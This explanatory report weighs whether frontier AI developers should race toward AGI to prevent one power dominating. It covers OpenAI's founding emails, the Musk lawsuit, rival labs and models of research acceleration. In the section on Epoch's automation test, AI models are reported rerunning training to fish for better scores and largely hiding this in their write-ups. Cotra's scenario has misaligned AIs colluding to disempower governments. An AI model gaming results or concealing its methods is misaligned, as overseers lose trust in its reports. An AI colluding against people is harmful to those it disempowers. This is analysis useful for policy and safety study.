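# Should Frontier AI Developers Race Toward AGI to Prevent a Unipolar Outcome?

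## What is a unipolar outcome, and how could racing prevent one?

A few companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Several of their leaders say the technology carries serious risks. One reason they give for building it anyway is essentially that someone will build AGI regardless, and a company or country that got there alone might gain power over everyone else, so those who fear that outcome should be at the front too. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google in 2015. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), applies similar reasoning to governments. Amodei thinks holding back either deprives people of AI's benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

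In this report, a developer is racing if it develops AI faster than it otherwise would because of what rivals are doing or may do. A company can develop AI without racing if it would move at the same speed without rivals.

### AGI, superintelligence and the frontier developers

There is no single agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a research group that tests AI models, describes it as AI that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR also cites a 1997 definition from work on international security, which required a system usable in essentially any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The 1997 definition is perhaps the most useful of the three for discussing dominance, because power over other people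 rests on factories and armies as well as on office work.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every domain. Most worries about dominance concern superintelligence, or an AGI becoming superintelligent through recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces better AI). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, a company with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new kinds of weapons to seize power.

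A frontier developer is a company whose most capable models are at or near the best in existence. In December 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) put the three within a few months of one another in June. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Mehran Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs. Among models that anyone can download, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

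### One power or several

In a unipolar outcome, one developer, state or AI system gains lasting power that no one else can check, whereas in a multipolar outcome several actors with advanced AI can still check one another. A company can have the world's best model and most of the customers and still be far from a unipolar outcome, so long as governments, courts and rivals can stop it.

Cotra compares keeping other actors in check once AI is very capable to policing, where officers need cars to catch criminals who have cars. AI systems can already find security holes in a huge range of important software, so developers rely on AI to find and patch the holes fast enough. Cotra expects the same pattern to spread to fraud, propaganda and drones, until every country's military depends wholly on AI to protect it from everyone else's AI. An actor without comparable AI would then have no real defence,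 which is why the gap between the leading developer and the next matters so much to the argument for racing.

"Unipolar outcome" overlaps with an older term, "singleton", which Nick Bostrom used in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. A singleton might also form without anyone seizing power, if all advanced cultures came to hold the same values, or if a moral code spread because it benefited those who followed it.

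Bostrom holds that a singleton can be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and overcome other coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. A bad one would bring down a whole civilisation, since no healthier neighbour would be left to overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform. Developers say they fear one kind of singleton, in which one party gets so far ahead in AI that the rest never get a say. Few would race to prevent a world republic founded by treaty, though that would also be a singleton. Bostrom wrote that an agency with a "decisive lead" in AI could use its superiority to keep others from catching up, above all in the technologies on which its security depends. Superiority large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else is called a decisive strategic advantage.

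A head of government, and not only a company, could become the dominant party. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a very small group could take control of humanity's future and estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up in control. The estimate combines gut judgments with a simple model and assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company are less likely, at about 8% in total, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government.

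If AI systems don't do as they are told, the dominant party could be a system that nobody controls. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define a scenario as unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future, and multipolar if several do. They count AI systems rather than companies or countries. These counts can differ, and having rival developers may not protect people. Cotra describes a case in which the American and Chinese militaries each run on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and the two sets of systems cooperate to disempower both governments.

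### Number, closeness and pace

People who say that competition prevents dominance may be referring to how many frontier developers there are, how close they are to one another, or how fast the whole field moves. A new entrant can change one of these without changing the others.

Take an invented case. Developer A leads, B is three months behind A, and C is six months behind. Now D joins.

- If D enters nine months behind A, the number of developers goes from three to four, and A's lead over its nearest rival is still three months.
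- If D enters one month behind A, the number is again four, but A's lead has shrunk from three months to one.
- If D enters two months ahead of A, then D has the lead, and anyone worried about dominance must now worry about D.
- If D's arrival frightens the others into hurrying, AGI might come a year sooner with every gap between developers the same as before.

All four are "more competition". Only the second plainly does what the argument for racing wants.

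The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the best model a developer can be and still count. By Raschka's figures, a three-month limit would exclude Moonshot by a couple of days, while a six-month limit would include Amazon.

Closeness is what the word "lead" measures: the time by which one developer's best models are ahead of the next developer's. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a small model that shows why it could matter. In its simplest version there are two AI systems, and the one that starts first attacks the other as soon as it can. An attack, in their sense, is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet put up a defence. Write *AT* for the time the first system needs to prepare and carry out its attack, *DT* for the time the second needs to prepare its defence, and *LT* for the lag between them. The outcome is unipolar when

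*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20. If the second system lags the first by 15 days, its defence is ready on day 35, too late to stop the attack. If it lags by 5 days, its defence is ready on day 25, and both systems survive. The time each system takes to become capable doesn't affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both. The model isolates the effect of the lag, but it makes the strong assumptions that an attack always works against an undefended rival and that the two systems can never strike a bargain. It also includes only two systems, so it doesn't show what a third would do.

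Pace is the speed at which the frontier as a whole advances. It determines how much time everyone has to make AI safe and prepare for it, and how much of an advantage a given lead provides. If AI improves twice as fast, a three-month lead gives the same advantage that a six-month lead used to. So the gap in what two developers' models can do can widen even if the developers stay the same number of months apart. Outsiders may not see that gap, since they can compare only the models that companies release.

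Amodei's September 2026 proposal depends on treating the speed of AI development separately from how close developers are to one another. Under this proposal, which Amodei calls pacing, capability gains would slow so that safety work could keep up, but development would not stop. Companies in democratic countries would slow down together, with government support where competition law is an obstacle. The aim is to gain time without any company losing its commercial position or the United States losing any of its lead. In a follow-up two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admitted that speed and closeness are not always separable for a single company. A leading developer has more influence over the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

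OpenAI promises in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Its stated reason is the fear of a late race that leaves no time for safety. Keeping the promise would remove one developer from the race and ease the pressure to hurry, but it could also put the project it helped further ahead of everyone else. A company concerned about both safety and one project's dominance would have to decide which worries it more.

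### The argument in five premises

With the terms in place, the argument for racing comes down to five claims. It needs all of them.

1. Someone will build AGI soon, whatever this developer does. If AGI would not arrive without this developer, then staying out would prevent a unipolar outcome more surely than racing could. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and it is the infeasible part that does the work here.

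2. The first to build it could gain lasting dominance. The claim is about a serious possibility, not a certainty. It requires a lead that the leader can turn into power, and power that lasts after rivals have built AGI of their own.

3. That would be worse than having several developers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively agree, for AI systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, draws a line somewhere else, between power held by "a small handful of companies" and power that people hold in a decentralised way. By the definitions above, a handful of companies that can check one another is already multipolar, and Altman still counts it as the bad outcome. Someone who wants what Altman describes needs more than a second or third developer at the frontier.

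4. This developer's taking part makes dominance less likely. The comparison is between two futures, one with this developer in the race and one without it, and it has to include the chance that the new entrant becomes the dominant one. OpenAI's Charter holds that the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because advocacy alone would not be enough. That is a claim about having influence, and having influence does not automatically mean making dominance less likely.

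5. The gain outweighs the added risk of unsafe deployment and the time lost. A developer in a hurry may release, or use internally, a system it has not made safe. Its presence may also bring AGI sooner for everybody. Amodei puts a high value on the time: an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, spent on alignment research, could in his view greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

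A little algebra shows how the claims fit together. Let *p*(out) be the chance of a unipolar outcome if the developer stays out, and *p*(in) the chance if it races. Let *U* be how much worse a unipolar outcome is than a multipolar one. On the other side, let *r* be the amount by which racing raises the chance of a catastrophe from unsafe AI, *C* how bad that catastrophe would be, and *T* whatever else the world loses by having less time, such as the chance to debate and pass laws. Racing is then worth it if

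[*p*(out) − *p*(in)] × *U* > *r* × *C* + *T*.

If racing cuts the chance of a unipolar outcome from 20% to 15%, the two disasters are equally bad, and *T* is zero, then racing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a catastrophe by less than five percentage points. If the lost time is as bad as two percentage points of catastrophe risk, the limit falls to three. These numbers are made up, and nobody can measure the real ones precisely. But the formula makes it harder to conclude that we should race merely because dominance would be terrible. That is aLone claim about *U*, and whether to race depends just as much on the difference between *p*(out) and *p*(in).

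Some companies build frontier models partly or entirely for other reasons. Anthropic's best-known rationale is what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top," in which a successful, careful developer pushes its competitors to adopt safer practices because they want the same recruits and customers. That could be a good reason to build frontier models even if no one could ever dominate. Amodei says explicitly that the phrase does not describe a sprint to finish a safe system before someone else finishes a dangerous one. Yet in the same essay he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is much closer to the argument for racing. Companies often give both reasons.

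## Which developers have raced to stop a rival from dominating?

OpenAI is the clearest case. Months before the company existed, its founders told one another that someone other than Google should build AGI first. Elon Musk's xAI has a similar origin. Anthropic's and Meta's reasons only partly overlap with OpenAI's, because people who run AI companies tend to mix three different fears.

People who fear that one company will dominate want a second company close behind it. Those who fear careless developers want a careful company in front, and could accept a monopoly if the monopolist took enough care. Others fear authoritarian states and want democracies ahead. A single American company with an enormous lead would achieve that, but it would also be the kind of dominance the first group fears.

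### OpenAI against Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. Since it was probably coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn startup-style rewards if it worked. The email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit, contains the first premise of the argument for racing and a short version of the fourth. Altman didn't discuss how a second project would affect Google's speed.

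A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The project would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", which seemed safest to Altman because it spread power out. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious, and Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it.

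Their worry centred on DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, which Google had bought in 2014. Musk later testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But in a 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, he said OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page didn't take AI safety seriously enough, a problem Google could have fixed while remaining dominant.

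OpenAI was racing, in this report's sense, before it had done any research. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't, and eventually put in $38 million. On launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

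Musk sounded more anxious in his emails from early 2016. OpenAI (2024) published one of them in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a timeline it released during the lawsuit, with contents presumably selected to suit its case. Musk wrote that DeepMind probably had a more than 10% chance of succeeding within two or three years, and that overestimating competitors is far better than underestimating them. That may be sensible advice for one company, but if every company follows it, each will think it is further behind than it is, and hurry. Three days later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence in that email that DeepMind had such a philosophy.

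OpenAI first tried to stop a rival from dominating by giving its research away. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk in March 2016 that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. The founders had already heard the main objection that January, when someone wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no cure-all for safety and might be "actually very dangerous". The published copies black out the sender's name, although some readers attribute the email to Hassabis. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could use the published research to build unsafe AI. He concluded, and Musk agreed, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. Sutskever wrote that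 everyone should enjoy the benefits, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", even if sharing helped with recruitment for now.

This exchange changed the argument more than the participants seem to have noticed. Publishing everything might have produced dozens of nearly equal developers, but with the risk Sutskever described. A company that keeps its science secret adds only one rival to Google, and the world then has to trust that company.

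### The founders turn the argument on Musk

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders wanted to get well ahead of their rivals, not just counterbalance them. In a July memo about what it would take to build safe AGI, Sutskever wanted the best results in the field every year, an increase from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible, and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras could put OpenAI far ahead of the competition. A new entrant that gets far ahead poses the same danger of dominance as the rival it set out to stop.

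China was becoming a feared rival too. The same month, Musk forwarded an article about its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman agreed and outlined a path for OpenAI from nonprofit to for-profit company and then, at an unspecified date, to government project.

All this needed far more money than donations could supply, so the founders negotiated over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold between 50% and 60% of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. He thought a board of sixteen was suitable if it really might decide the fate of the world, and he would have about a quarter of the influence on it. He wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else on the board was truly against him and his allies.

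Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted, but on 20 September 2017 they instead sent Musk and Altman a letter that is also among the court exhibits. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one. They therefore argued that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could design one that prevented it. Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they answered that he had shown during the negotiation how much absolute control mattered to him, and that he might well decide to keep it as AGI approached. They added that their freedom to resign wasn't much of a safeguard, because by then the company would matter more than any individual in it.

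They also told Altman they couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, as his stated reasons had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied nine minutes after they sent the letter. He wrote that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing free money for their startup.

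I think this letter is the best thing anyone in the dispute wrote about dominance, because it applies the argument to its writers' own side. A person's intention to give up control later means little if nothing forces them to act on it.

In January 2018 Musk warned that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that everyone except Google would become irrelevant without dramatic action. He suggested expanding OpenAI, AI work at Tesla, or both. Brockman replied that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. Musk left the next month. That December he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%", and told its leaders to raise billions a year or forget it. OpenAI did raise billions, so his forecast was never properly tested. Still, eight years later Google is one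 of three companies within a few months of one another, which is a reason for caution about predictions that a particular rival will soon leave everyone behind.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI soon included a formal counterpart to Brockman's limit in its Charter, first published in April 2018 according to Willison (2026), a software developer who traced OpenAI's commitments about AGI. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it, a commitment often called "stop-and-assist". It wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

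OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise formally remains in place. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both set conditions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the new company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The campaign group Not For Private Gain lists the whole Charter, including the stop-and-assist clause, among the commitments that survived the restructuring. The clause was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026.

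The Charter has little legal protection against being rewritten, however. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter. It also requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as a change in who controls the company, a new mission or a move of headquarters out of California. Rewriting the Charter isn't one of those changes. Delaware asked for advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which might include changes to the Charter.

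OpenAI's leaders have also stopped talking about the promise. Euronews (2026) compared the Charter with the principles that Altman published in April 2026 and found no mention of stepping aside in the principles. It concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so, which slightly overstates the change because Altman didn't withdraw the promise. He wrote that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Collaborating for a period is a much smaller commitment than ceasing to compete.

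Even a company that meant to keep the original promise would have trouble knowing when to act. The clause applies if another project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, but the leading companies are only months apart, so when a rival is close, OpenAI probably is too. The Charter also names no outsider to judge whether the rival is "value-aligned", so OpenAI can decide that for itself. I suspect the clause would matter only if OpenAI had fallen well behind, when it would have the least to lose by stepping aside.

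### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI. Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that a group inside OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, and that scaling was not enough without work on safety. These beliefs mostly reflect the fear of careless builders, which leads naturally to the race to the top. Founding Anthropic did turn one frontier developer into two, but Amodei didn't give that as the reason. The domination Amodei worries about in later essays is mainly by authoritarian governments, and starting another American company is an odd way to prevent that.

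Musk founded xAI in March 2023, according to OpenAI. The next month he told Carlson that he wanted to create a third option beside Google and Microsoft-backed OpenAI. He and Altman had founded OpenAI in 2015 with a similar aim, but it was now one of the two companies he wanted to counter. He also had a safety reason, hoping that an AI that sought the truth and wanted to understand the universe would find humans too interesting to destroy. Around the time he started xAI, Musk also signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. Doing both is consistent with wanting a pause but not expecting one, and also with being behind and wanting time to catch up.

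Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the fullest public case against concentrated AI power in *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict and it would have to put some of them first. He concludes that safety must come from a balance of power. For example, he expects that courts would be fairer than they are now if everybody had a superintelligent lawyer, whereas a person who had the only one could win even when in the wrong. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business. He also finds it strange that people who expect AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it.

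Zuckerberg objects to any small group holding superintelligence, including businesses, governments and AI itself, and briefly adds that democratic countries should lead. He writes that most other laboratories build AI for institutions, so power will favour institutions if those laboratories lead and individuals if Meta's principles lead. That doesn't follow so easily, because a billion people with personal agents on Meta's servers would all depend on Meta. The agents would also be unequal, since Meta plans to offer a free version and auction extra computing power to people who can pay.

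Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it independently, would reduce that dependence. *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (Axios, 2026) reported that Meta was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and had promised to release those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta committed to opening only some of its models. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that Meta was also trailing its competitors when the essay appeared. A company that is behind has commercial reasons to dislike concentration, whatever else it believes.

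### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024 over the alleged betrayal of OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in April 2026. ABC News reported that both sides told the jury OpenAI existed to keep AGI out of any one person's control, and that each accused the other of trying to control it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead.

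The most useful new evidence about 2017 is Altman's testimony that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). If true, this counts against the most charitable reading of Musk's emails, that he wanted control only temporarily. Altman also recalled the co-founders asking what would happen to that control if Musk died, and Musk suggesting that it might pass to his children. Fortune (2026) reported this testimony, along with OpenAI's view that the suit was sour grapes meant to help xAI. Altman is an interested witness, and Musk's lawyers attacked his honesty with testimony from Sutskever and other former OpenAI figures, as described in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

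Musk told the court that he had never objected to OpenAI having a for-profit arm, but that "the tail shouldn't wag the dog". He said the arm's profits would be capped and it would close once AGI was achieved. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). The restructuring moved OpenAI away from the nonprofit model it had adopted in 2015 out of fear of Google.

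On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, as reported in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal.

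### Is the fear a cover for ambition?

Several facts support the suspicion. The founders' proposals for preventing concentrated power often put the founders themselves in charge. Altman proposed a committee of five that included himself, the company Musk proposed would have started under his control, and Sutskever wanted OpenAI far ahead of everyone else. Sutskever and Brockman also admitted in their 2017 letter that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had been driving their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't pushed harder on the question of control. OpenAI says Musk said on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, but its only evidence is its own recollection.

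Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. A separate Fortune (2026) article reported that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine tax filings and eventually dropped every reference to safety. OpenAI replied that the new wording served the same goal, and it still writes about safety elsewhere. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising", the business that pays for Meta's computers. The criticism is fair, but a company can leave its source of revenue out of an essay and still be sincere about power.

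Other evidence suggests that the founders' fear of an AGI dictatorship was sincere. They wrote the same things in private as in public. Altman expressed his worry about Google in an email to one person, seven months before there was a company to promote. Musk repeatedly declined shares in OpenAI's for-profit arm, according to OpenAI itself, which had a strong motive to make him look greedy. The strongest evidence comes from September 2017, when Sutskever and Brockman risked losing Musk, their main funder, rather than accept his terms. They had already told him that they would give up shares and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire, in order to work with him. People who were using the fear to get rich would probably have accepted his terms.

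I don't think the founders invented the fear. Ambition seems to have come in later, when each founder had to decide who could safely hold the power instead, and being sincere does little to prevent a wrong choice. A better test is what limits the founders accept on themselves. Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes, according to the blog post *The Man Who Cannot Be Overruled Wants to Talk About Balance of Power* (2026), although he has promised an independent board with power over the safety criteria for releasing models. OpenAI's nonprofit has a safety committee that can halt a release. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general matters when the company went public in November 2026, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors.

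It is hard to know in advance how well such limits will hold up under pressure, and the best-known test of one is discouraging. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Staff revolted and investors pressed for a reversal. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board.

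## Could one developer pull far enough ahead to dominate?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are only months apart, and in most industries a lead that short doesn't give a company power over a government. Some people expect AI to be different because they think a month's lead will matter far more once AI systems do most AI research.

### From a lead of months to a large gap

The computer scientist I. J. Good described the basic idea in 1964, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts. Good thought the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. In June 2026 Cotra set out what this might mean for companies that start close together:

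1. The leading companies are a few months apart, and their products are fairly interchangeable.
2. One of them reaches what Cotra calls AI research parity, roughly the point where AI does AI research as well as people do. Its research speeds up enormously.
3. The next company is still months from that point and moving at the old speed. The leader uses those months to make what would once have been years of progress.
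4. When the second company gets there, its research speeds up too, but by then the leader's systems are vastly more capable. In calendar time the companies are as far apart as ever.

Cotra sees "a good chance" that a company a few months ahead at the time would pull far enough ahead to dominate. How large the gap becomes depends on how much research speeds up.

Suppose that capability doubles every 3.6 months at normal speed. A developer three months ahead then has systems 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, times as capable as the follower's. Now suppose the leader passes a threshold at which its progress becomes twice as fast. The follower needs three months to reach the same threshold, and in that time the leader makes six months' worth of normal progress, so the gap is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. If the leader's progress becomes ten times as fast, it makes thirty months' worth, and the gap is about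 320. In general, with a lead of *L* months, a speed-up of *s* and a doubling time of *D* months,

gap = 2^(*s* × *L* / *D*).

| Lead | Leader at normal speed | Leader twice as fast | Leader ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 320 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 10 | 100,000 |

The best argument for having a rival close behind is in the last column, where cutting the lead from three months to one reduces the gap from 320 to 7.

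All of these calculations depend on assumptions. The doubling time comes from METR's time horizons, which measure how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the growth of these horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

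METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so a time horizon is only a proxy for general capability. A horizon 320 times longer is the difference between a job that takes a person a day and one that takes more than a working year. Nobody knows how much advantage that would give in a cyberattack or a war. The figure of 320 also depends heavily on the doubling time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a different fit to METR's data, with a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which only their developers can run. At that rate, the gap would be about 44 times.

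### How much has AI sped up AI research?

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

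Much of the public case depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI creates by combining many benchmarks into one score. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks this number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

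METR also guessed that AI itself causes about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the speed-up, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Doubling a company's progress takes much more than doubling its researchers' speed. Capability grows partly through bigger training runs and partly through better algorithms. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

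Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, research output grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast would then take 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times the labour, with a lot of uncertainty, and compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

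By the same reasoning, the last column of the table is a long way off. For progress to be ten times as fast, algorithms would have to improve more than ten times as fast, which would take more than a hundred times the labour unless experiments also got more computing power. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes a white paper by Geoffrey Hinton and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, who think such speed is possible. They estimate that once AI does research at expert level, one developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year's advances take weeks; if they took five weeks, progress would be about ten times as fast as normal. They call such an explosion far from certain, because a shortage of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns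 or slow training runs could each prevent it.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gave a less dramatic explanation for METR's finding in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that dates from 2024. Anthropic may simply have got the same gain as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which developers train through trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that speedup to AI assistants, which were not good enough then. Anthropic had no such jump in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025.

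METR's reasons for crediting AI are mostly secret, so outsiders can't determine whether it is right. But whichever explanation is right, nostalgebraist's history shows that a twofold speed-up at OpenAI was not enough to shut out other companies. The speed-up put OpenAI ahead of everyone for a while, but then Anthropic caught up and overtook it.

Epoch AI tested models on a harder task, carrying out a whole research project without people (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Each had to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the published technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

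Neither model came close to matching the human technique's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but this fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for the method slowing training and excluded gains from improper reruns. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5's working included the phrase "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models largely hid this in their write-ups. Newer models that had apparently memorised the published technique still failed to match it, so the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

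These results are compatible with METR's, because METR measured a company where people choose the projects and AI does a growing share of the work, whereas Epoch had AI work without them. Epoch tried only one technique, with models that their makers have since replaced. Still, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also lists a lack of creativity and judgement among the agents' limitations, and as long as people have to supply those, they will limit how fast the work goes.

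Full automation might not produce a runaway, either. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings persuaded Davidson that the first stage is much stronger than it had seemed. The second is more doubtful. Anthropic's twofold speed-up shows that a fixed supply of computing power doesn't prevent all acceleration, but it could still limit progress later. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which extra labour alone can't provide.

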